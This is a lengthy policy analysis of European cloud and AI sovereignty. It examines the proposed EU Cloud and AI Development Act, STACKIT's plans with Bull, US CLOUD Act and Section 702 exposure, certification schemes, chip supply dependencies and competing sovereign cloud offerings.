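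Private companies would have no such duty at first. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), companies in critical sectors could carry out similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make them compulsory. These sectors include energy, banking and health, which overlap with the "regulated and strategic" customers that Bull and Schwarz Digits describe.

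### Points for European hardware

The act would also require public buyers to award points for "Union added value" when they buy innovative cloud services or AI systems. They would consider, among other things, whether a bidder uses hardware designed or manufactured in the EU. Servers from Angers might help STACKIT earn these points, although the rule also covers critical components, which would include the chips.

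The Commission sets no number of points. To see what the rule could cost, suppose an authority awards up to 60 points for price, using a common formula:

*price points = 60 × lowest price ÷ bidder's price*

A non-European bidder asks €1 million and gets all 60 price points. A European bidder that is otherwise equally good gets 5 extra points for added value, so it needs only 55 price points to tie. It can therefore charge about 9% more (60 ÷ 55). With 10 extra points, it could charge 20% more.

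But the draft also requires these criteria to be "ancillary and not decisive", and in the example the added-value points would decide the result. If courts read the phrase strictly, the points could never change the winner and would be almost useless. Parliament and the member states should clarify this before they pass the act.

Large data centres could also benefit from being designated "strategic projects". The Commission could grant this status to a site that met at least two of five criteria, one of which is using chips, servers or quantum computers from the EU. This would give Schwarz Digits a further reason to put Bull servers into Lübbenau or Dummerstorf, but it would have to apply and meet another criterion, such as supporting essential public services.

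Under the act, member states would also aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized companies, a category that includes neither Bull nor Schwarz Digits.

### How far the act has come

The act was still a proposal on 18 November, according to the latest version of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). A week earlier, members of the European Parliament had presented a report on the act. They want it to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its tech industry compete globally, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text.

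The act would affect sales even later, so Bull and Schwarz Digits can't count on it to bring in customers for their first servers. If it entered into force in mid-2027, member states would have until mid-2028 to assess their risks, and some authorities could take until mid-2029 to move.

### The Commission's own cloud contracts

The Commission has already tested a similar approach in its own purchasing. It opened a tender for sovereign cloud services in October 2025 and named four winners, including STACKIT, on 17 April 2026.

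To compare the bids, the Commission scored sovereignty on eight objectives, including legal control, supply-chain transparency, openness of the technology and security. It then assigned each bidder a level from SEAL-0, no sovereignty at all, to SEAL-4, a complete EU supply chain from chips to software. Bidders needed at least SEAL-2, which means that a provider follows EU law without the customer having to add technical protection for its data. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) gives these results:

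| Winner | Level |
|---|---|
| Post Telecom with OVHcloud and CleverCloud (Luxembourg and France) | SEAL-3 |
| STACKIT (Germany) | SEAL-3 |
| Scaleway (France) | SEAL-3 |
| Proximus with S3NS, Clarence and Mistral (Belgium, France and Luxembourg) | SEAL-2 |

SEAL-3 means that suppliers outside the EU should not be able to disrupt the service. It is a good result for STACKIT, but the Commission reached it more than six months before the MoU with Bull, so it does not cover Bull's servers or AI software. SEAL-3 is also different from level 3 in the proposed act, for which STACKIT would have to apply separately.

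The most disputed winner was probably Proximus, whose offer uses S3NS, a joint venture of the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud. European companies operate the service, but it runs on Google's technology. The Commission sees this as proof that foreign technology can meet the minimum level under strict conditions. Strict supporters of buying European could equally conclude that the minimum is too low.

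The tender is worth up to €180 million over six years, according to ITPro's *European Commission awards digital sovereignty contracts, backs Google Cloud involvement*. Split evenly, that is at most €7.5 million a year for each winner. STACKIT probably gains less from the revenue than from being able to cite the contract to other public buyers, who are free to use the Commission's criteria.

### AI gigafactories

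The EU's largest planned purchase of AI computing is the gigafactory programme. In July 2026, the EU invited companies to bid for up to seven centres, each of which the Commission expects to cost at least €4–5 billion. The programme's headline total is €30 billion, but *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU has committed only about €1 billion and that the chips will still be American.

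The money does not come as a building grant. The EU and the participating states promise to buy computing time once a centre is running, and the companies have to finance construction themselves. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critical article from a digital policy group, sets out the terms:

- The EU's purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of a centre's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match them.
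- The first €1 billion comes from the current EU budget.
- A further €4 billion depends on the budget after 2027, which the EU has not adopted yet.

These sums and equal contributions from member states make up the €10 billion of public money in the headline total. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes to attract the other €20 billion from private investors. At the 17% cap, the committed €1 billion would support about €5.9 billion of equipment, or €840 million each if seven centres shared it equally.

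Operators still have to sell the rest of their computing time, and the tender allows hyperscalers to be anchor customers too. The services these companies offer from a gigafactory may be exempt from its sovereignty conditions. Open Future objects that a programme meant to reduce dependence on American cloud companies could end up relying on them for income. The Commission responds that European demand will take time to grow, and bidders have to show how they would broaden their customer base.

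Schwarz Digits and Deutsche Telekom are both competing for a gigafactory, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026). No bid by Bull has become public, but its October MoU with České Radiokomunikace concerns a gigafactory for Central and Eastern Europe, so Bull may be involved in one as a supplier. No winners have been reported so far, and Bull and Schwarz Digits have not announced a joint bid.

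### Merz on the eve of the announcement

On 2 November 2026, the day before Bull and Schwarz Digits presented their plan, Merz told an AI conference in Berlin that digital sovereignty in AI was "a truly existential question". He said Germany had to avoid complete dependence on others "at all costs" and should aim to develop and run its own technology along the whole supply chain, from hardware to software. He admitted this would take an enormous effort.

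Taken literally, Merz's statement goes well beyond the joint paper, which accepts foreign technology from trusted partners. It is closer to SEAL-4, which none of the Commission's four winners reached. Merz probably meant a long-term direction, since he also said Germany wanted to work with like-minded countries and named Canada and France.

In practice, Germany is more open to American technology than the speech suggests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI* that Amazon and NVIDIA were among the companies that pledged more than €225 billion of investment at a summit in October. Germany also wants to quadruple its AI computing power by 2030, which would be hard without American chips.

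### Should public buyers favour European suppliers?

The economic case for favouring European providers begins with scale. A cloud company has to pay for engineers, security and data centres however few customers it has, so a small provider has higher costs per customer and finds it hard to compete on price. Merz's anchor customer is supposed to give such providers enough business to bring those costs down. The joint paper describes the same mechanism, in which public orders lead to investment and skilled jobs in Europe. STACKIT's growing revenue and heavy losses are consistent with a provider that needs more customers, although its owner can afford to cover the losses while it finds them.

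Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former president of the European Central Bank, recommended a cloud and AI act in his 2024 report on EU competitiveness. He argued that Europe needs computing and AI for long-term growth, and should keep its own capabilities where sovereignty matters most, such as in security and encryption. On this view, paying a somewhat higher price is like buying insurance against a foreign supplier or government cutting off the service.

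Connect Europe (2026), which represents European telecoms operators, also wants public demand to create real opportunities for European providers. Its members sell cloud services, so they stand to gain. But it asks for "proportionate" sovereignty requirements and warns that special zones for data centres could let a few large investors crowd out smaller ones.

The opponents' most concrete objection is that public bodies would pay more, because they would choose from fewer suppliers, and those suppliers would have less reason to keep prices down. The Commission evidently takes this seriously, since it wrote an exception for disproportionate cost. *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* (Euronews, 2026) describes the act as "intrusive market engineering", without which the Commission could not triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years.

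Preferences could also delay access to better technology. According to the Parliament's researchers, American companies dominate almost all the major layers of software, so an authority that excludes them may have to wait for a European equivalent or do without. France and Germany accept the point in their joint paper, which calls for continued access to "state-of-the-art digital solutions". Buying from a German cloud would not remove the other obstacles that the Ifo economics institute sees to Germany's use of AI, including skills shortages, weak digital public services and a continued reliance on paper.

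The act could also lead to a trade dispute. The Parliament's researchers found that several EU stakeholders support it, while its critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory and worry about their access to the market. The researchers also note that the United States has been pressing the EU to weaken its digital rules. Merz raised the possibility of an American reaction at the 2025 summit, when he discussed a German levy on online platforms.

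The value of preferring European providers depends largely on how likely a foreign cut-off is and how far those providers' costs would fall with more customers. Nobody has measured either well. Even a small chance of losing its systems may justify a court or hospital paying 10 or 20% more, but hardly justifies it for a swimming-pool booking site. This difference supports the risk-based approach that France, Germany and the Commission all favour.

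Some supporters of European technology think the act would do too little. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build an open European alternative. One of their objections is to the "public order" threshold, below which an activity needs only level 1. An American hyperscaler with data centres in the EU could probably reach that level by assessing itself. If they are right, many authorities could keep their present suppliers, and STACKIT would have to compete for their business on price and quality.

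## How independent would the system be of foreign law and foreign suppliers?

Stan reports that when the plan became public, Bernie Wagner of Schwarz Digits said it would show that Europe can innovate "entirely on its own terms". The German release that APA-OTS distributed promises an "independent" European ecosystem. The claim of independence holds fairly well for data as long as customers use only services that STACKIT runs itself, but it doesn't hold for hardware, because the accelerators would very probably be American designs manufactured in Taiwan.

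Independence here means protection from three different risks:

- Data access: a foreign state obtains a customer's data.
- Shutdown: a foreign state or company stops a service that is already running.
- Supply cut-off: a supplier withholds the next generation of chips, or spare parts for the current one.

A system can be safe from foreign law and still depend on foreign suppliers. American chips in a German company's own data centre are hard for an American court to reach, but they age, and the owner may not be able to replace them. STACKIT advertises that its European location protects against both data access by US authorities and shutdown through sanctions.

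### The CLOUD Act, step by step

The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) is a 2018 US law on criminal investigations. It grew out of a dispute with Microsoft, which refused to hand over a customer's emails stored in Ireland because it thought an American warrant did not apply there. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the act and made the location of the data irrelevant.

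A demand for data works like this:

1. Investigators go to a judge. To get the content of messages or files, they normally need a warrant, which requires good reason to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime. For simpler records, such as the name on an account, a subpoena can be enough.
2. They serve the warrant on a company that provides communications or computing services and falls under the jurisdiction of US courts.
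3. The company has to produce all the relevant data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the servers are in Virginia or Frankfurt.
4. The company can object. The act created a special procedure for data covered by the laws of countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as the UK. Otherwise, the company can ask the court to weigh the conflict with foreign law, but the court may still order disclosure.
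5. The company hands over the data. A court can forbid it to tell the customer.

STACKIT warns in its guide to the act that European customers can neither prevent such a disclosure nor have it legally checked. This is a little exaggerated, since an American judge has to approve a warrant first, but a customer who never hears about the demand can't contest it.

The act also conflicts with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which does not allow personal data to be sent abroad on the basis of a foreign court order alone. An American cloud company could therefore face an order that it can't obey without breaking European law. In June 2025, a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He added that this had not happened so far.

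### Section 702 and its lapse

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is for espionage and counter-terrorism rather than criminal cases. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) describes it as a power to surveil non-Americans outside the United States without a warrant and to compel American companies to help. The law calls these companies "electronic communication service providers", a category that includes cloud companies.

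The US Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains the procedure. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification to a special court, along with rules for searching the collected data. If the court approves the certification, the government can direct providers to help with its chosen targets for up to a year. The court does not approve each target. A German engineer who works on a sensitive technology could therefore become a target even if no one suspects her of a crime.

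Congress let section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), intelligence agencies had used it to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year, and collection would continue despite the lapse. The Congressional Research Service explains that a transition rule keeps existing orders valid until they expire, and a court had reportedly authorised the programme for one year in March 2026. Once that authorisation expires, the government would need an individual court order for surveillance that section 702 used to cover.

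| | CLOUD Act | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Criminal investigations | Foreign intelligence |
| Approval | A judge approves each warrant | A special court approves the programme for up to a year |
| Targets | Anyone whose data may be evidence | Non-Americans outside the United States |
| Whom it binds | Providers under US jurisdiction that control the data | American communications and cloud providers |
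| Status | In force | Lapsed in June 2026; orders from March 2026 last up to a year |

The lapse of section 702 may not protect European customers for long. According to Michigan Public, the US government credits section 702 with contributing to over 60% of the president's daily briefing, so it has a strong reason to want the power restored. Congress could do that during the term of a cloud contract, which can run for five years.

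American agencies can also spy abroad without a provider's help, for example by breaking into a network. Only good security protects against that, whether or not the provider is European-owned.

### Is a European-owned cloud out of reach?

A European headquarters and European infrastructure aren't enough to put a provider outside the scope of the US CLOUD Act. US courts look at how much business a foreign company does in the country, and the act covers only data the company controls. STACKIT's *Facts, Company Information, and Certifications at a Glance* argues that customer data is out of scope because the company's headquarters and infrastructure are purely European, but STACKIT's own guide to the act uses a wider test that includes providers with "significant business activities in the USA".

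The Schwarz Group operates in 34 countries, including the United States, where Lidl has had supermarkets since 2017. An American court could certainly order Lidl's US company to hand over its own records, but that company presumably can't open a German hospital's files on STACKIT. To get those files, a prosecutor would have to show either that the German cloud company itself does enough business in the United States to fall under the court's jurisdiction, or that the group's companies are so closely connected that the court should treat them as one. American courts usually respect the separation between sister companies.

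The group's American supermarkets could still matter indirectly. If a US court issued an order against the group, it could fine the group more easily because the group has property in the US. The group also owns XM Cyber, a security company founded in Israel that has American customers. XM Cyber is more relevant than the supermarkets because it handles customers' technical data, but that would not automatically give it control over files in STACKIT.

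Staff can also create a connection to American jurisdiction. STACKIT says that development, operation and data processing take place only in Germany and Austria. If it let an administrator log in from Texas, American authorities could serve an order on someone able to fetch the data. An American citizen working in Germany is a smaller risk, though US courts can in some circumstances subpoena citizens abroad. A careful provider would restrict access by role and location and record every administrator's session.

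STACKIT's catalogue includes American software, such as Microsoft's Windows Server and SQL Server, and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which belongs to IBM. Microsoft does not gain control of a customer's data just because its program runs on a STACKIT machine, so it would normally have nothing to disclose. STACKIT itself runs the data software of Dremio, an American company, and promises that no telemetry, meaning automatic reports about how the software is used, leaves the platform. Some risk remains because updates, error reports and remote support sessions can expose data to the vendor.

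STACKIT goes further in its guide to the CLOUD Act, assuring customers that it uses "only European solutions", but its own catalogue contradicts that. The guide's narrower claim, that STACKIT uses no American components "that would be subject to disclosure", is much easier to defend.

The CLOUD Act can apply even to a German software company. SAP has a large business in the United States, and under RISE it runs the customer's software. If its staff can read the data, SAP may have to comply with an American warrant even though STACKIT owns the machines. The same risk would apply to Bull if it ran its AI platform as a service. Bull's business abroad would matter little if customers installed their own copies and gave Bull no access.

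An American prosecutor who wanted the hospital's data in the penicillin allergy example would normally have to ask the German authorities for help if STACKIT's staff in Germany ran the model, and those authorities would decide under German law. If an American company ran it, the prosecutor could go to that company directly. Encryption with the hospital's own key protects stored files in both cases, but the model has to read the doctor's question and the passages in plain text. To protect data during this step, STACKIT offers "confidential computing", in which the processor keeps a program's memory encrypted. This technology usually comes from the processor makers, which are American.

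Requiring data to stay in the EU doesn't remove its exposure to American law. The law firm CMS notes in *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* that the European Health Data Space, an EU law, requires certain bodies to store and process electronic health data in the EU, with some exceptions. An American provider could meet that requirement by storing and processing the data in Frankfurt and still be subject to the CLOUD Act.

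States could still obtain data held under European jurisdiction. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have allowed a prosecutor in one member state to order a provider in another to produce data directly. A French prosecutor could use these rules to seek data from STACKIT.

A system can lose its legal independence if a foreign company buys one of its suppliers. Techzine's *Dutch government selects Stackit, Lidl’s sister company, as its cloud alternative* reports that the Dutch immigration service stopped using the messaging service Zivver after an American company bought it. The Dutch government's framework agreement with STACKIT prepares for this with an exit clause in case the provider moves outside the European Economic Area, according to Techzine's *KPN launches sovereign cloud with STACKIT in the Netherlands*. A foundation owns most of the Schwarz Group and the French state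 owns Bull, so a foreign takeover of either looks unlikely. The risk applies more to the software they offer. Schwarz Digits says Germany's Aleph Alpha signed a definitive agreement on 16 September to combine with Canada's Cohere. Customers who chose Aleph Alpha as a German supplier will have to look at who controls the combined company.

### What C5 and SecNumCloud check

C5 is a catalogue of security criteria for cloud services that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has published since 2016. It covers areas such as access rights, encryption, backups, physical security and incident handling. An independent auditor checks the provider and writes a report. A Type 1 report covers whether the safeguards are suitable at one point in time, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year.

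C5 requires a cloud provider to disclose its exposure to foreign law, but not to be immune from it. The provider has to state where it processes data, which country's courts have jurisdiction and how it responds to official requests for data, so that customers can decide whether this is acceptable. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have C5 reports for many of their services, so having a C5 report doesn't distinguish a European cloud from an American one.

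STACKIT has a C5 Type 2 report covering its infrastructure and 21 cloud products. It advertises more than 40 services, so about half may fall outside the report, although products and services may not be counted the same way. German law generally requires a current C5 report for health data in the cloud. The hospital therefore couldn't use Bull's AI platform for patient files until such a report covered it, and an existing report doesn't automatically extend to new software.

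SecNumCloud, a qualification from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, has similar security requirements, but since 2022 it has also required legal independence. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU and store and process customer data there. No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24%, and all such shareholders together no more than 39%. If the provider relies on a foreign company's technology, that company must not be able to reach customer data, and the provider must be able to keep the service running without it.

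STACKIT's August 2026 list of certificates does not include SecNumCloud. STACKIT's ownership would probably not be an obstacle, but it would still need to go through the audit, which often takes more than a year. The gap is awkward for a Franco-German offer because French policy directs ministries to SecNumCloud services or an equivalent for their most sensitive data. Bull's state ownership would not exempt STACKIT from this requirement.

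SecNumCloud allows American software. S3NS, the Thales company that uses Google's technology, qualified in December 2025. ANSSI therefore accepts that a European operator can contain the legal risk of foreign software, but it does not certify that the operator could obtain new versions indefinitely.

### Zscaler, Snowflake and the layer above the cloud

Cloud customers want applications, and many of the ones they already know are American. Schwarz Digits has therefore brought several of these to STACKIT, which helps sales but puts foreign companies back into the system at the application layer.

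On 28 July 2026, Schwarz Digits (2026) announced a partnership with Zscaler, a Californian security company. Zscaler's software stands between employees and the applications they use, checks each request and connects each user only to the application they need. To find malicious content, such software often has to decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. It can therefore access information that the storage system holds only in encrypted form. A hospital could keep its files on German servers, encrypted with its own key, and still send every question about them through Zscaler's software.

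The partners say that STACKIT hosts and operates the service in German data centres and that security-vetted staff provide support in German. According to STACKIT, the data never leaves German jurisdiction, and a "Unilateral Cut-off" guarantees continued operation and protection from access by non-EU countries in a geopolitical crisis.

STACKIT's product page gives no technical details of the cut-off. Presumably STACKIT can cut the connection to Zscaler and keep the installed software running. That would protect against data access and an immediate shutdown. But security software needs constant updates on new attacks, so a version cut off from its maker gets less useful every week. Customers would need to know how long the licence lets STACKIT keep running the software, who holds the decryption keys, whether Zscaler's engineers ever log in and whether anyone has tested the cut-off with real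 traffic.

STACKIT's page also describes its C5 certification as BSI-verified proof of the highest level of cloud security. The BSI writes the criteria, but a private auditor checks whether they are met, and the C5 audit does not test the claim about foreign access.

Much less is public about Snowflake. The notice of 17 September says that integrating it gives customers freedom of choice and access to "European and global providers". It describes no safeguards and does not say who will operate the software. Snowflake normally runs its service itself, on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If its own staff ran the version for STACKIT's customers, US authorities could demand the data under the CLOUD Act. The risk would be much smaller if STACKIT ran the software without giving Snowflake access, as it does with Dremio. "Integration" might even mean that Snowflake's software runs elsewhere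 and reads files stored in STACKIT, in which case data would leave the sovereign cloud with every query.

CrowdStrike, another American security company, also belongs in this group. Schwarz Group companies are to consolidate their own security on its Falcon software, according to CrowdStrike (2026). In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The accident showed how quickly a supplier can stop a running system through an update, though it had nothing to do with foreign law. Testing updates on a few machines first is a good defence against both accidents and sabotage.

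Schwarz Digits is working on stricter services for government. According to its *Shaping digital sovereignty together* (2026), it plans to develop technical "control layers" with the BSI, as well as a public cloud for confidential government data in 2026 and a later one for information classified up to "Secret". These services might exclude some of the American products that ordinary customers can choose.

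### Who would supply the parts?

The partners have not named their suppliers. The following table assumes that Bull builds servers on NVIDIA's current platform, which is the likeliest choice.

| Part | Likely supplier | Country | European option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | NVIDIA, or AMD | United States | None for training large models at scale |
| Central processors | NVIDIA, or Intel and AMD in other servers | United States | SiPearl (France), for some servers |
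| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | None in comparable volume |
| Networking | NVIDIA, Broadcom | United States | Bull's own BXI network |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | None for the most advanced chips |
| Server assembly | Foxconn and Bull | Taiwanese company with a Czech factory; France | Already in Europe |
| System software | OpenStack and Linux; NVIDIA's drivers and CUDA | Open source; United States | STACKIT can maintain the open-source parts |

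The accelerators are the hardest components to replace. NVIDIA designs them in California, and most AI software relies on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. AMD sells competitive chips, and choosing them would reduce the dependence on NVIDIA, but AMD is also an American company.

In NVIDIA's rack-scale systems, the central processor comes with the accelerators and uses the same fast internal links, so Bull can't swap it for another brand. NVIDIA bases this processor on technology from Arm, a British company with a Japanese majority owner. In smaller servers, Bull can more freely combine processors and accelerators from different makers.

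South Korea, home to two of the three main memory makers, has shown no sign of wanting to cut off European customers. The current memory shortage is the more realistic danger.

Europe is in a better position on networking than on the other items in the list. Bull develops BXI, a network that connects the servers in a supercomputer, and Alice Recoque is to use it. BXI could replace NVIDIA's or Broadcom's equipment between servers, but not the NVLink connections inside an NVIDIA rack.

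TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips for NVIDIA, AMD and most of their rivals. This is probably the system's most concentrated dependence, because a war or blockade around Taiwan would stop deliveries regardless of what any government wanted. When Bull announced its agreement with Foxconn, it cited an estimate by the bank ING that Europe has about 8% of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity. Very little of that capacity can make advanced AI chips. TSMC and European partners are building a plant in Dresden, but it will make older types of chips, mainly for cars and industry.

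The partners emphasise server assembly most, but it is the least scarce part of the supply chain, since many companies can put finished chips on boards and boards into racks. Assembly in Angers does let Bull inspect the machines, test their firmware (the software built into the hardware) and keep spare parts nearby, but the factory can't build servers unless the chips are delivered.

The system would be most independent in its system software. OpenStack, the open-source program that manages STACKIT's servers, storage and networks, "forms the backbone" of its cloud, according to the OpenInfra Foundation's *Meet STACKIT GmbH & Co. KG*. STACKIT has a permanent right to run, inspect and change the code, which it does not have with Nvidia's CUDA. If every foreign contributor stopped working on OpenStack, STACKIT would have to fix faults itself, which would be expensive but feasible.

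### What US export rules could do

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips need a licence for export. Its rules apply to American chips even after they leave the country, and to many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, whoever sells them. An NVIDIA accelerator shipped from Taiwan to the Czech Republic is therefore subject to these rules even if it never passes through the United States.

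The controls introduced since 2022 have mainly targeted China, and companies in France and Germany have generally been able to buy freely. But the bureau can act quickly and without a vote in Congress. In April 2025, it sent NVIDIA a letter requiring a licence, with immediate effect, to sell its H20 chip to China, and NVIDIA wrote off about $4.5 billion.

A rule from the last days of the Biden administration shows how US export controls could divide the EU's single market even when they aren't aimed at Europe. It would have let companies in France and Germany buy advanced AI chips almost without limit, but capped sales to many other countries, including Austria and the Czech Republic. STACKIT has a data centre in Austria, and Foxconn's plant for the joint servers with Bull is in the Czech Republic. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

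Once the chips had arrived, STACKIT would own the servers and could keep running them. NVIDIA says its chips contain no kill switch, so a new export rule would not turn the machines off. But STACKIT might need an American licence to sell them, move them to certain countries or pass them to certain users. If the US government put STACKIT on a restricted list, American suppliers could no longer send it spare parts, controlled software or technical help without permission.

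The installed chips would slowly wear out. With no replacements, the number left after some years is:

*accelerators left = accelerators at the start × (1 − yearly failure rate)^years*

If STACKIT had 5,000 accelerators and 5% failed beyond repair each year, about 3,870 would still work after five years. At 10%, about 2,950 would. The hospital's application would keep running. The larger loss would be that competitors elsewhere would be using chips several times as fast, which matters far more for training new models than for searching patient files.

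Sanctions are a more immediate danger to services that a foreign company runs. In 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself. An organisation facing American sanctions would be safer with STACKIT's core services, because STACKIT is not an American company and would not have to switch them off. The organisation might still be unable to buy American applications through STACKIT's catalogue.

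### Could European processors replace the imports?

Europe has some promising chip designers, but none offers a full replacement for foreign chips. The French company SiPearl designed the Rhea1 central processor for supercomputers, including part of JUPITER. The chip uses Arm technology, and TSMC manufactures it. A later version could take over ordinary computing in Bull's servers, such as preparing data or running databases, but it could not do the work of thousands of GPUs.

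VSORA in France and Axelera AI in the Netherlands are developing accelerators for running already trained models. This is a sensible place to start, since hospitals and authorities mostly need to run models, and chips that only do this can be simpler than chips that also train them. For STACKIT to adopt them, the chips would have to be available in volume, run the popular open models without much extra programming and cost less per answer than NVIDIA's. STACKIT could test the chips cheaply by installing a few servers and sending them routine requests. Training would have to stay on American chips for years, probably well beyond the first servers from this partnership.

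A European design would not fully escape American export rules either. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, designed its own advanced chips, but in 2020 the United States barred TSMC from making them. It could do so because TSMC's factories use American technology. A European designer is far less likely to face such a ban, but it would depend on the same factories.

Europe has some leverage. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs for its most advanced chips. A trade conflict would therefore hurt both sides, which makes a complete cut-off less likely. This leverage is a poor basis for a data centre's purchasing plan, though, because ASML also needs American parts and a European government would hesitate to threaten to withhold the machines.

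### Is it just relabelled dependence?

Critics call the practice "sovereignty washing", which was also the headline of an October 2026 article in the German trade magazine *manage it*. STACKIT uses the term too, for vague marketing promises without verifiable substance. An article on longform.social makes a similar criticism of the Schwarz Group's own use of Google Workspace, Google's office software, on STACKIT. Users' devices encrypt the data before sending it, which the article calls a pragmatic improvement but not true digital sovereignty, because Google remains subject to American law.

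The same criticism applies in part to the Bull plan. When a public body pays extra for a "European" server, most of the money could go to NVIDIA and the memory makers. If thousands of customers move to such servers, Europe will buy more American chips.

The best reply is that the three risks do damage at very different speeds. Once a foreign authority has copied a patient's file, nobody can undo it. A shutdown can close a hospital's systems within hours. If chip supplies are cut off, the existing machines keep running for years, so the operator has time to find other chips, use the old ones for longer or wait for the dispute to end. So it is reasonable to pay for control of data and operations first, even while the chips come from abroad.

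This reply is weaker if a government uses one risk to create another, for example if Washington threatened to withhold new chips unless Europe agreed to wider data access. Europe would have to take that threat seriously if it had no alternative. STACKIT judges digital sovereignty by whether a party can break off negotiations whenever it likes. By that standard, STACKIT is close to sovereign in its dealings with suppliers of cloud software, but neither it nor Bull could break off negotiations with NVIDIA today. "European-run" would therefore describe the planned system more accurately than "independent".

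How much the chips should count depends on the scoring method. STACKIT promotes its own standard, ES³, whose criteria the audit firm BDO has verified. It grades services on nine dimensions and takes the lowest grade as the overall result, so imported accelerators could lower the whole system's grade if the assessment includes hardware supply. The Franco-German paper published by BMDS lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so a German cloud with American chips would score better under its method.

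The ratings below apply the paper's six dimensions to Bull servers with NVIDIA chips in STACKIT's own data centres. The governments set no scores, so the ratings are judgements, and a more detailed contract could change several of them.

| Dimension | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power to enforce rules | Fairly strong | Both companies have their top owners in the EU and answer to European courts. The paper also asks suppliers to disclose their dependence on other countries, and the partners have not named their chip supplier. |
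| Ability to design and use technology | Medium | Bull can design servers, cooling and networks, and STACKIT can run a cloud. Neither designs accelerators. |
| Value created in Europe | Medium | Cloud operation, software development and final assembly create European jobs, but much of the hardware budget would probably go to American and Asian suppliers. |
| Data protection | Strong for STACKIT's core services; uncertain above them | STACKIT's staff and data centres are in the EU, and American law probably does not reach services it runs alone. Protection for Snowflake, SAP and Bull's platform depends on who operates them. |
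| Substitutability | Medium | OpenStack and OCP designs make it easier to change supplier. CUDA makes it harder, and Bull has not published a list of its platform's components. |
| Resilient infrastructure | Medium for running systems; weak for new ones | STACKIT can keep installed machines going under European control. New accelerators would depend mainly on one American designer and one Taiwanese manufacturer. |

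## How does the plan compare with rival services and earlier European projects?

Most rivals of the planned system also run on American accelerators, so customers would choose mainly by who owns the cloud, whose software it uses and whether it is available yet. The system's European ownership would be an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft, and its mostly open-source cloud software would be an advantage over the French and German clouds built on Microsoft's or Google's technology. It would have neither advantage over OVHcloud or Scaleway, and nearly all of these rivals are already available. Earlier European projects have a poor record, and Bull was a shareholder in one that failed, though STACKIT starts with customers that most of those projects never had.

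### What customers can already buy

Amazon opened its AWS European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026 in Brandenburg, the German state where Schwarz Digits is building its Lübbenau data centre. The cloud launched with more than 90 services, and Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion by 2040. German subsidiaries run it separately from Amazon's other clouds, with staff who live in the EU, and Amazon says it could keep working if it lost its connection to the rest of the world. In a sponsored article, Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), Amazon's chief technologist for sovereign cloud, Mustafa Isik, presents it as a way for EU organisations to keep data in place, run independently and comply with EU laws on the digital resilience of financial companies (DORA) and cybersecurity in critical sectors (NIS2). The parent company is still American, so the legal exposure under the CLOUD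 Act remains.

Microsoft sells three kinds of sovereign cloud, which BASTA!'s *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud* (2026) distinguishes by control and compliance. The Sovereign Public Cloud adds safeguards to Microsoft's ordinary European data centres. The Sovereign Private Cloud runs on machines at the customer's or a partner's site. In a National Partner Cloud, a local company operates Microsoft's technology. On 20 October 2026, Microsoft expanded the range with more ways to work disconnected from its network, customer-held encryption keys, and oversight by European staff. Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) sees a gap between this kind of operational control and real independence from the supplier. That seems right, since even disconnected customers depend on Microsoft for updates.

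Microsoft's two best-known partner clouds are Bleu in France and Delos in Germany. Bleu belongs to the telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini, which founded it in 2021. It became generally available only in October 2026, with several dozen services, and is expected to offer about 100 by the end of the year (Clapaud, *Le cloud Bleu est là*, 2026). Delos is a subsidiary of SAP and serves only the public sector. In June 2026 the consultancy Sopra Steria agreed to help public bodies move to Delos (Mittelstand Cafe, *Sopra Steria schließt strategische Partnerschaft mit Delos Cloud*, 2026), but it is unconfirmed whether any German authority can now order the full service. S3NS is a similar partner cloud in France that uses Google's technology.

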